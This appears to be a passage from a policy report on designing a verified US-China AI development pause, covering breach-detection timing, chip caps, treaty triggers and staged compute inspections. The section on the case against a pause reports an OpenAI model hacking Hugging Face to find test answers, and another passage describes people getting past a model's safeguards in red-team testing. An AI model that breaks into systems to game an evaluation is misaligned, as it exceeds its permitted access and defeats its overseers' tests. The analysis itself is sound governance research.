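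Gan assumes the follower always has 12 months to respond to a breach by the leader, but the leader could also cheat faster as its compute grows. If the follower's window to respond shrinks too, and 12 months' worth of progress is decisive, cooperation ends at month 12.4.

The model also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is decisive in itself. In Gan's calibration, a follower that cheated from the first day would overtake the leader, but the leader would restart on schedule at month 36 and still reach the most advanced level first. This follower would therefore gain from cheating only if a temporary lead is valuable, for example because a country could use it to attack its rival.

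A real breach would probably be smaller than the one Gan models, in which the follower restarts its whole programme. The proposers of Plan A, a detailed scheme for a US-Chinese pause, expect a secret project to have about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading labs had before the deal, according to *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*. If Gan's follower could use only a thirtieth of its own compute, it would need more than 21 months to catch up if it broke the deal at the start of the pause, and about 14 months if it did so after two years. The window would stay long enough throughout the 36 months, although inspectors would find a small project harder to detect.

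Even when both bounds on monitoring allow a pause, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, because a government that expects its rival to race will race too. Gan's result therefore shows when a pause could hold, not that governments would agree to one. It also covers one review period at a time, whereas governments that expected to keep renewing the pause might accept a bad period for the sake of later ones. The model also leaves out false alarms, which could end a pause early.

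The direction of the result is more reliable than the dates, because the follower's catch-up time must fall as long as its compute grows and the gap stays fixed.

### How fast chips and methods are improving

Gan's six-month doubling means that compute quadruples each year. Recent growth has been a little slower. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip production*, total computing capacity from AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling roughly every seven months. Epoch AI also found that the capacity of the chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. If growth in total compute slows to that rate, the last supportable month under Gan's equations would be about 27 instead of 18.9.

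Growth in computing power may slow further even without a treaty. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time it takes to build. Companies might also order fewer chips if they could not train better models. But computing power may understate what a secret programme could do. According to Epoch AI, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in the past year, compared with 2.6 times for compute. A government that restarted in secret would probably use many agents as researchers.

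Developers are also finding ways to get the same results from less compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that this algorithmic efficiency improves two- to sixfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the rate at about sixfold, but its estimates range from no improvement to fiftyfold. If efficiency improves about threefold a year, a model that needed 10,000 advanced chips to train in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Inspectors would therefore have to watch ever smaller groups of chips to catch the same breach.

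### Whether a cap on chips would help

In Gan's model, a complete freeze on chips would stop the window from shrinking. If the freeze began with the pause, the follower would need about 15 months to catch up, however long the pause had lasted. If it began a year later, catch-up time would stay at about 10 months. That is longer than the 8.61 months in the main example because a cheater would receive no new chips while catching up.

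Better methods could undo much of this. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year and the follower could use every improvement, its effective compute would double about every seven and a half months without new chips. Gan's model does not include improvements that build up unused during the pause. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that if companies are allowed to study dangerous algorithms but not use them, a country that broke the deal could apply all of them almost at once.

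A cap might also slow improvements in methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the gains from better algorithms depend heavily on scale. Together, the innovations it tested made very small models about eight times more efficient than an older design. For a far larger training budget, chosen to represent 2023, it estimated that switching to the transformer design behind today's language models increased efficiency 352-fold by itself. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of tasks that AI can complete, and finds that halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of task length. Neither paper studied a pause, and a cap on the total number of chips would still let a cheater gather many of them for one large run.

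Forethought, a research group, leans towards halting chip growth first and letting capabilities rise slowly through better software. Its strongest reason is that governments can add chips later if needed, but would be very reluctant to destroy existing data centres. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, argues for the opposite, because chips are easier to guard than algorithms, which leak to secret projects, and because spare compute lets developers use safer but less efficient methods. The post accepts that extra chips make a collapse of the deal more dangerous, and cites another co-author's estimate that the chance of a breakdown or serious decline within ten years is about 50 per cent.

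Stockpiled chips add risk even if nobody cheats, because the unused compute could lead to a very fast takeoff when an agreement ends, as the AI Futures Project warns. But faster progress after a pause can also reduce some risk, because it means less time spent with each dangerous model. Gan's earlier paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), finds that even a pause in which nobody learns anything can lower total risk if it starts early enough. This result assumes that each advance is no more dangerous when developers make it faster.

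Gan's model supports capping chips at least until inspectors have shown how quickly they can find a breach, because nobody knows before then how short a window the two countries can safely accept.

### Tightening the terms as a phase goes on

A detection standard that is adequate on the first day of a pause can become too slow even if no one changes it. Suppose the agreement requires inspectors to find any breach within a year. At the start, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, so the standard barely works. A follower that starts cheating at month 12 of the pause needs only 8.61 months, so inspectors who found the breach after ten months would meet the standard but be too late.

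The agreement should therefore set a stricter standard for each period, based on the window at the end of it. For a phase that runs from month 12 to month 18, inspectors need to be able to make 0.0539 findings a month from the outset, rather than the 0.0445 that is enough at month 12. Reviews should also become more frequent, because the monitoring needed rises faster later in the pause. In the main example, it rises by 17 per cent over the first six months and by 24 per cent between months 18 and 24.

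Fixed review dates could come too late if chip production surged. The parties could instead hold a review whenever total declared compute had grown by an agreed amount, with a deadline in case inspectors could not agree on the count. The frequency of reviews would then depend on how fast compute was growing, which is the main cause of the danger.

Governments should agree on the whole series of inspection standards when they sign. North Korea agreed to declare its nuclear programmes before it had agreed on how the declaration would be checked, and the talks later failed over sampling. A government that had promised only to discuss stricter inspections at month 12 could similarly refuse them then, when its rival would have less time to respond than at the start. The agreement could also bar both countries from installing more chips if inspectors miss the deadline for the next standard, until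 they meet it.

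## How an AI pause would begin, be reviewed and end

Stricter inspections can make a pause last longer, but an agreement also needs to specify what triggers the first limits, what happens by default at each review date, and what test must be met to lift the limits. Two of the four most prominent proposals specify almost none of this.

### Four proposals

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to prevent superintelligence until developers can build it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a ban on training any model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Training DeepSeek's R1 model had already taken about four times that limit. Training runs that used between 10²²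 and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer.

Scher and colleagues describe six stages that could lead to this treaty and beyond it. In the first two, the governments exchange information and give each other notice of large training runs. In the third, they negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them. The treaty takes effect in the fourth. The fifth is for solving the problems that make superintelligence dangerous, and in the sixth the world builds superintelligence. Scher and colleagues call this a hypothetical scenario and give no dates.

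Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scheme for a US-Chinese pause, includes dates. The project's *AI 2040* presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the plan, the two governments reach a deal in 2029, after a series of alarming advances convinces Washington that it is losing control of events. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), they first locate and monitor nearly all AI chips, then let companies build more capable systems under a ceiling that both governments raise at the same rate. Around 2035 they pause development at AI that matches the best human experts and put vast numbers of copies to work on alignment. Development restarts around 2040.

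Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) is much less specific. Anthropic wants the world to have the option of a pause, and expects it would join one if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It says a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", but does not propose answers to any of these.

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the speed of automated AI development, including technology and rules. OpenAI helped shape the wording, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. thezvi's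 *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* pointed out that this made it easier for people to sign even if they disagreed about whether a slowdown was needed.

| Proposal | What starts the pause | Who decides | What applies before it | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | The treaty takes effect | A council led by the United States and China | Disclosure and notice of large training runs | The council agrees to lift the limits |
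| Plan A | AI matches top human experts | The United States and China jointly, each regulating its own companies | A shared ceiling that rises in step | Researchers are very confident in alignment |
| Anthropic | Other leading developers verifiably stop too | Not specified | Development continues while researchers work on verification | Not specified |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Not specified | Not specified | Development continues while governments build the tools | Not specified |

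### What should start the pause

Anthropic wants a way to pause in case AI systems start improving themselves faster than society can manage the risks, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development if society struggles* (2026). Anthropic's figures show how hard it would be to tell when that had happened. In May 2026 its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its products and systems. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Research staff estimated that AI had increased their output fourfold, which Anthropic suspects is also too high. Without a measure agreed in advance, each developer could pick the figure that suited it.

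Scher and colleagues would start a pause before a dangerous capability appears, because nobody can reliably predict when one will. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, inspectors would also have to control how people use it, which is much more intrusive than controlling training. Plan A's trigger depends on AI reaching a certain capability, but the governments would already have inspectors and a ceiling in place when they had to judge whether AI had reached that capability.

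Scher and colleagues' first three stages contain no limit on training. A company that expected the ban would have good reason to train its largest models first, and a government could use the time to build secret data centres. The United States and China similarly added new trade measures shortly before the Busan truce. Under "Pacing the Frontier", companies can likewise keep building while governments develop the tools. Plan A leaves less time before limits apply, but Astral Codex Ten says the technology for monitoring data centres would take one to two years to prepare.

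A standstill during the talks would reduce this danger. Each government could promise that no company under its control would train a model with more compute than was used for the largest model already declared. Neither government would then gain by prolonging the talks to finish a bigger model. Inspectors could not fully verify the promise at first, but a large breach would be harder to hide than a small one.

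### What would justify lifting the limits

Finke looked for guidance in earlier agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None listed conditions for ending the whole agreement once it had achieved its purpose. Most specified only how a member could leave. Negotiators of an AI pause would therefore have little to copy when writing such conditions.

Finke proposes four ranked criteria for judging a condition that would relax the limits. First, the condition should be accurate, meaning that it is met only when the risks have been dealt with, even if companies try to satisfy it on paper. Second, it should leave governments enough sovereignty that they would agree to it. Third, it should be verifiable. Fourth, it helps if a similar condition has worked before. Finke grades seven options against these criteria.

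| Option | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition for relaxing the limits | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
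| Conditions specified later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

Preparedness covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with advanced AI. It is the only option that Finke grades high on accuracy, but governments would still have to choose a test. In one test Finke describes, people spent 3,000 hours in total trying to make an AI system produce harmful content, and nobody succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If governments had made the first result the condition for raising a limit, they would have raised it even though people could still get past the system's safeguards.

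A panel of experts could judge safety as a whole, but governments might not accept its verdict. One government may worry most about rogue AI and another about unemployment, or both may be willing to accept more risk than the panel would. Counting incidents is easier, but someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause incidents on purpose. A low count under the limits would also be weak evidence of what would happen without them.

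Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for ending a pause, including a years-long record of success in alignment research and a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence. They leave the details open, which could repeat the problem with the phrase "linked to demilitarization" in Gaza's October 2025 plan. A government behind in AI could always say that there was no consensus yet.

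Finke proposes limits that would apply from the first day and last five years, and deliberately leaves the conditions for relaxing them until later. During the five years, a new organisation would propose those conditions, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The parties would have to agree to them. If they could not, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. Finke models this on the 1985 ozone convention, except that the limits would come before the research.

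This is better than a promise to keep talking, because the limits stay in force while the organisation works. But the organisation can only make proposals, so the governments will still have to answer the hardest question after five years. They could narrow that question at the start by agreeing on which risks the tests must cover and who may run them, even if nobody can yet say what counts as a pass.

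### Fixed terms and the right to leave

Finke warns that developers who expect a time limit to expire can use the remaining time to prepare for a race. This happened under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships. Any party could end the treaty with two years' notice, and Japan gave notice in December 1934. Japanese engineers designed the Yamato, the heaviest battleship ever built, during the notice period and began construction in 1937, after the limits had lapsed. An AI company could similarly stockpile chips, data and untested methods.

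Finke's own recommendation has this weakness, because the limits end unless the parties agree to extend them. A government that wanted to race would only have to refuse every proposal until the five years were over. Cooperation lasts only about 19 months in Gan's main example, far less than five years, so the agreement would probably need a cap on chips or much cheaper monitoring.

Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty has no end date. A review conference would meet every three years, but only a consensus of the council could amend the treaty. Since the council would begin with just the United States and China, either could keep the main limits in force indefinitely by refusing to change them. No government could gain by waiting for the treaty to expire, but one that wanted more capable AI might decide to leave.

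Finke would let a party withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events. The notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, has just acquired enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. Members need to be free to respond before the data centre is finished. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so Finke chose the same period. It is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements. If every country capable of building frontier AI had joined, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

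Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice of withdrawal, during which the departing country would have to give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable. Leaving would therefore not help a member stay ahead of a country outside the agreement. Members would instead have to stop that country themselves, with sanctions at first and military force as a last resort. But a member that had decided to race might keep its chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions.

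Plan A is meant to make a breakdown less dangerous by letting each side undo what the other has built since the deal. American data centres would be built in places such as Mongolia and Chinese ones in places such as Canada, so that each government could destroy the other's data centres without attacking the other's territory, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Each side's chips could also carry switches controlled by the other.

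A great deal depends on this threat because a race that broke out later would move faster. Forethought calculates that total compute in Plan A grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes AI improve itself five times faster, a race that broke out in 2033 would run 25 times faster than one in 2030, and a race in 2040 about 600 times faster. But carrying out the threat would badly hurt the country that did it. If the United States cheated and China destroyed American data centres, China would probably lose its own in return, so it might prefer to keep its chips and race. The threat to end the US-China trade truce has the same weakness.

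### A review date with no agreement

Suppose two governments have agreed to limit the compute that anyone may use to train a model, and the first review date has arrived. Safety research has advanced, but one government thinks it hasn't advanced enough and wants to keep the limit, while the other thinks it has and wants to end it. The agreement could specify that, if they don't reach a decision, the limit stays the same, doubles or lapses.

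The table shows the value of each outcome until the next review. More capable AI adds up to 10, and a catastrophe subtracts 100. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Default term | Gain from better AI | Risk, as the cautious government sees it | Risk, as the confident government sees it | Worth to the cautious government | Worth to the confident government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit stays | 0 | 1% | 1% | −1 | −1 |
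| Limit doubles | 4 | 6% | 2% | −2 | 2 |
| Limit lapses | 10 | 20% | 5% | −10 | 5 |

If the limit lapses by default, the confident government can get the outcome it likes best by turning down every compromise. It breaks no promise, so it faces no penalty. The cautious government would accept a doubled limit to avoid a race, but it has little to bargain with.

If the limit stays by default, the cautious government can hold out instead. The confident government can still withdraw, which would start the same race. Suppose sanctions and lost trust would lower its payoff for withdrawing from 5 to 1. That is still better than the −1 it gets by staying. The cautious government should then offer a compromise, but if it thinks the other is bluffing and refuses, the default that looks safest could end in a race.

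With these figures, if the limit doubles by default, the confident government gets 2 by staying, and it will stay if the penalty for withdrawing is more than 3. If the limit is unchanged by default, the penalty must be more than 6 to keep that government in the agreement. So the limit should stay the same by default where penalties are heavy, but a partial rise may be safer where they are light.

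If the cautious government is right about the risk, a partial rise that doubles the limit adds five percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. Governments can lower the limit again, but they may not be able to recall a model already trained. The confident government could also block agreement at every review to get another rise. After four reviews the limit would be 16 times as high, much as a state in Fearon's model can lose nearly all its territory through small concessions. The agreement could therefore allow only one automatic rise, and only after outside evaluators had tested models trained at the existing limit.

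AI would keep advancing even under an unchanged limit, because methods keep improving. If efficiency triples each year, the same limit would allow the equivalent of nine times as much training after two years. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well. Without such restrictions, the governments should account for software improvements before deciding whether the limit can be raised.

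### The case against a pause

*Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (Internet Governance Project, 2026) argues that earlier alarms proved false because, three years later, humanity still existed and US unemployment was only 4.3 per cent. This is a fair reason to distrust confident predictions of doom, but it is weaker evidence about systems that could do AI research without people, since none existed in those three years. The article also came out before July 2026, when an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face to look for the answers to a test. The harm was limited, but the incident showed that developers can lose control of a model during an ordinary evaluation.

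A pause would have drawbacks even if it worked. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would mean giving up useful AI, hurting companies and investors, and ending the American lead. A government could also misuse the power to monitor data centres and researchers. Astral Codex Ten adds that a long delay leaves people exposed to dangers that AI might help with, such as pandemics and nuclear war. It favours a delay of a decade or two, partly because arms control agreements tend to break down eventually.

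It is also unclear who would join a pause. Anthropic warns that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it only let the least careful developers catch up. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Goldstein (2026) thinks China is unlikely to take part and is interested in safeguards mostly as a way to reduce the American advantage. Astral Codex Ten, by contrast, argues that China should welcome an enforced tie because it is losing the race. Neither argument has been tested in negotiations. The AI Futures Project itself puts the chance of something like Plan A at only 5 to 20 per cent.

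These objections are strongest against a pause by one company or one country. The main objection to a verified pause by all the leading developers is that it would delay AI's benefits, and how much that delay matters depends on how likely a catastrophe is without a pause.

### Whether a staged approach is too slow

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 per cent, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, gives the end of 2028 as his median estimate for when AI research will be fully automated. That date is before Plan A's agreement begins. If Scher and colleagues' three preparatory stages started in January 2027 and took a year each, the first limits would apply in 2030. Anthropic notes that the inspections used in earlier arms control,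 and the trust behind them, took decades to build.

Some state legislators want AI companies to act before governments do. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, September 2026), sponsors from New York, Illinois and California called on frontier developers to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, with independent verification. They said AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act, but they did not mean the framework to replace legislation or a treaty. Such a framework could cover part of the wait for government action, though American companies would need to avoid breaking competition law, and it would do little about China unless Chinese developers joined.

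Skipping the preparation would also be risky. If two rivals agreed to stop overnight with no way to check on each other, each would have to assume the other might be cheating. Building the tools for checking in advance, as "Pacing the Frontier" proposes, would make a sudden pause more practical in an emergency.

The stages can overlap, however. Governments could adopt the standstill while they negotiate and test inspections, then lower the limit as the inspections improve. A cap at the size of the largest existing model would barely restrict companies at first. It would restrict them more as they acquired the chips for larger models, which would give governments a reason to finish developing the inspections and decide what should replace the cap.

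## Building up limits on AI computing power in steps

Inspectors could start counting AI chips almost immediately, but they may need years to develop reliable ways to check what the chips are doing. That difference would largely determine how quickly governments could tighten a limit on compute.

### Three checks, from easiest to hardest

A compute agreement would give inspectors three jobs. The easiest is locating large stocks of AI chips. It is harder to tell whether a declared data centre is doing a bigger training run than the agreement allows. The hardest is checking whether a developer's reports are true, for example whether the model it submits for a safety test is the one it actually uses.

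*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, concluded that inspectors could begin locating chips immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing security cameras to make sure none were removed. Future chips might prove their location by exchanging signals with servers around the world, since replies take longer over greater distances. But anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

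Detecting a large training run is harder because a government could disguise it as permitted work, and measurements such as power use probably would not reveal the difference. Inspectors could require a log of everything the chips did, then re-run a sample of that work in a data centre that both governments trusted not to leak secrets. Scher and Thiergart called such shared infrastructure "a tall order". They were more hopeful about slowing the connections between chips. For example, inspectors could divide a site into groups of 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow links between groups. The site could still answer users' questions, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would need physical access but would not have to see code.

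Inspectors could check a developer's reports using a secure mode, available on some chips, that runs only code both sides have approved. But existing chips may not be secure enough to resist a determined government, and researchers do not yet have good tests for many important properties of AI models.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three use technology: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. Cheaters could probably get around these technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence gathering. Governments could start using these with little preparation, but their effectiveness is unclear because it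 depends on how well a cheating government can keep its staff quiet. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one promising monitoring device in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. They expected most other methods to need years of research. These judgements date from 2025 or earlier.

| Check | Could start at once | Needs development | How undeclared chips could defeat it |
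|---|---|---|---|
| Where large stocks of chips are | Visits, counts and cameras | Chips that prove their location | The total is too low |
| Whether a declared site is running a large training run | Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Slower links, interception devices, trusted data centres | The run takes place elsewhere |
| Whether reported work is true | Interviews and whistleblower programmes | More secure chips, better tests of models | Inspectors test a genuine model while a more capable one stays hidden |

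### How complete the count must be

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on finding secret data centres. Advanced chips come from a narrow supply chain, which makes them easier to follow. Secret data centres may be hard to detect, and several small ones could train a model together. Export controls can make tracking easier by concentrating chips in fewer countries.

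Tracking can still be slow. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that provides computing power to Chinese firms, is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The US Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and its agents checked the company's sites with Singaporean officers in 2025. The case was still open in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). These investigators could ask Nvidia for its sales records and had the host government's help, but inspectors looking for Chinese-made chips in China might have neither.

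How much a gap in the chip count matters depends on the limit. Suppose each hidden chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second during training, roughly what Nvidia's H100 can sustain. The table shows how long hidden chips would take to exceed three possible limits on a single training run.

| Hidden chips | Limit of 10²⁴ operations | Limit of 10²⁶ | Limit of 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 7.9 years | 79 years |
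| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 9.5 months | 7.9 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 9.5 months |

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets its limit at 10²⁴ operations. As few as 1,000 hidden H100 chips could exceed that in a month, but Baker and colleagues designed their methods to oversee thousands of chips running for several months. If the limit were 10²⁷, inspectors could have nine months to find 100,000 hidden H100s before they exceeded it. Newer chips are several times faster than the H100, so inspectors would need to count computing power as well as chips.

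### What inspections would reveal

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued that the main obstacle to arms control is monitoring. Inspectors must see enough to confirm that a state is complying, but what they see may also help a rival attack it. If any inspection thorough enough to confirm compliance would also leave the state too vulnerable, the states will keep arming even though both would save money by stopping. Coe and Vaynman found this trade-off in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

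Data centres have two kinds of secrets. Their location and layout would help an enemy bomb or sabotage them, and their models, code and data would help a rival catch up. Counting chips mostly exposes the location and layout, but checking what the chips are doing may also expose the models.

The two governments would not lose equally. The United States has more to fear from a leak of its models, because it is ahead. China has far fewer chips, so each large site matters more to it, and a complete count of its chips would show exactly how far behind it was. Gan's model of a pause assumes that monitoring burdens both countries equally, but in practice the burden would probably differ at each step.

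Better methods can ease the trade-off between verification and secrecy. Russia's cover over the SS-25 missile let inspectors confirm the number of warheads without seeing the design. Slowing the links between chips would work similarly, because inspectors would examine the cables and not the code. Baker and colleagues also propose devices, vetted by both sides, that would analyse data confidentially, but each government would have to trust that the other had not hidden a flaw in them. Inspectors would still learn the location of any site they visited, although future chips might be able to reveal only their general location.

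### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have started talking about AI but have not announced any limit on compute. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, according to Roytburg (2026) in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. After Xi's visit to Washington that month, the White House announced that the two countries would hold another round by November and set up a channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was not clear which incidents would be serious enough to report. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that both governments confirmed the channel. In November, Bessent said they would also share methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on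 AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Chinese state media did not confirm this. Xinhua's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), does not mention guardrails but reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. The next day, Bessent described a narrower agreement that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

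Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its chip controls. Overseas data centres that serve companies from China and certain other countries must now identify their end users. Exporters also need more licences to sell chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with pending or ongoing sales have 90 days to obtain them, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that American officials were preparing for a possible Chinese response. Trump and Xi left the dispute over chip controls unresolved, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

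### Chip controls as leverage

Access to chips is one of the main things the United States could offer in a staged deal. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) judged after a summit in May that China was trying to prevent new export controls. The US government has also shown it can loosen controls. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, began reviewing applications to sell China chips like Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Baker and colleagues suggest that the United States could replace some bans with checks on how buyers use the chips. China could then earn more access by accepting more inspection.

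This leverage may be shrinking. AsiaOne reports that Bessent saw few Chinese orders for the H200 because China was trying to build its own chips, though he thought China was "probably many years behind". Chips are also a poor early concession because the United States could not take them back after a breach, and they would give a cheater more compute. Rented computing power would be safer, since the owner can cut it off, but the November rule makes rentals harder to arrange.

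New controls can also damage trust between stages. The Bureau of Industry and Security presented the November rule as a way to stop companies getting around existing restrictions, but to China it may have looked like a new penalty just before a summit. About two weeks after the May summit, the bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated a 2023 requirement that exporters obtain a licence to supply firms headquartered in China, even if those firms were located elsewhere. China cannot easily tell whether such measures are overdue enforcement or an attempt to gain bargaining power.

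Delaying restrictions can also do harm, because any chips diverted during the delay would later be missing from inspectors' counts. Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have delayed restrictions related to Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News. A staged deal should therefore specify which controls the United States will freeze and which it may still enforce. The United States could promise not to add restrictions on declared sites during a step, but continue to prosecute smugglers and give notice of major cases through the incident channel.

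Rental permits could also expire on a set date unless inspectors had certified the current step. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) set a similar default under the Busan trade truce when it suspended its rule on subsidiaries for one year. The rule was to return on 9 November 2026 unless the bureau extended the suspension. A president might still be unable to deliver what the deal promised, because some senators want Congress to review licences for selling advanced chips to China.

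### Declare, count, inspect, cap

This illustrative schedule assumes that the United States and China agree on all four steps before they begin.

| Step | What each side gives | Proof needed to move on | If talks stall | Failure it could repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare (months 0 to 3) | Both give sealed lists of chip sites. The United States freezes new controls on those sites. | Both lists delivered and inspection rules signed | Lists stay sealed, and neither side exceeds its largest declared training run | North Korea's 2008 declaration, made before the parties agreed how to check it |
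| Count (months 3 to 12) | Both open sites and sales records. The United States permits some rented computing. | Fewer than 100,000 chips missing in each country | Cameras stay, and owners move chips only after giving notice | North Korea's enrichment programme, outside the sites inspectors visited |
| Inspect (months 12 to 24) | Both give access to working sites and staff. The United States permits more rentals. | Inspectors catch at least 9 of 10 disguised training runs in trials | Counting continues, and neither side installs more chips | North Korea's reactors, whose delays held up every later step |
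| Cap (from month 24) | Both limit training runs to 10²⁷ operations. The United States grants longer permits for verified sites. | Fewer missing chips before each reduction | The current limit stays | The US-China Phase One deal, with no trigger for phase two |

The two governments can seal their lists with digital fingerprints, short codes computed from each entry. If an entry includes a secret random number, its code reveals nothing about the site, but changing the entry means the code no longer matches. In 2019 Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten proposed a sealed declaration of this kind for North Korea's nuclear programme. If talks stopped after the first step, neither government would have learned where the other's sites were.

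During the count, inspectors would check a random sample of entries before working through the rest. If 10 of 100 entries were false, checking 20 would catch at least one about 90 per cent of the time. But visits to listed sites cannot reveal a site missing from the list, so inspectors would also need factory and sales records. Suppose these show that two million chips reached a country. If inspectors count 1.9 million and owners can prove they scrapped 20,000, then 80,000 are missing. Those chips could exceed the 10²⁷ limit in about a year. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can treat a refusal to cooperate as itself a violation. Inspectors could also count every chip at a site they were barred from entering as missing.

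The third step is the most likely to run late, because it depends on technology that engineers are still developing. Work on the monitoring devices should begin during the first step. If they aren't ready by month 24, inspectors could slow the links between chips and visit more often, since Scher and Thiergart found that greater physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Because the devices would be less intrusive than these measures, governments would have a reason to finish them.

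In the trials, each government's experts would try to hide a training run at a test site. Ten trials may be too few, because a method that catches only 70 per cent of runs would still pass about 15 per cent of the time. The freeze on new chips during a stall would favour the United States, which has more chips. The freeze should therefore end for one country if an independent review finds that the other caused the stall.

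The limit should never be lower than inspectors can enforce. If they need six months to find hidden chips, 100,000 of them could perform about 6 × 10²⁶ operations before they are found, which is below the first limit. Once fewer than 10,000 chips are unaccounted for, the limit could fall to 10²⁶. If the governments agree on this rule at the start, each reduction will depend on what inspectors find, not on a new negotiation. The governments would still have to adjust the figures as chips and training methods improve.

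### Exposing sites before anyone is bound

A sceptic could object that the early steps expose both countries' data centres while leaving companies free to build more. A government could take part in the count, learn where its rival's sites are and then leave, and the rival could not take that information back. Coe and Vaynman's argument suggests that governments would foresee this and refuse to join.

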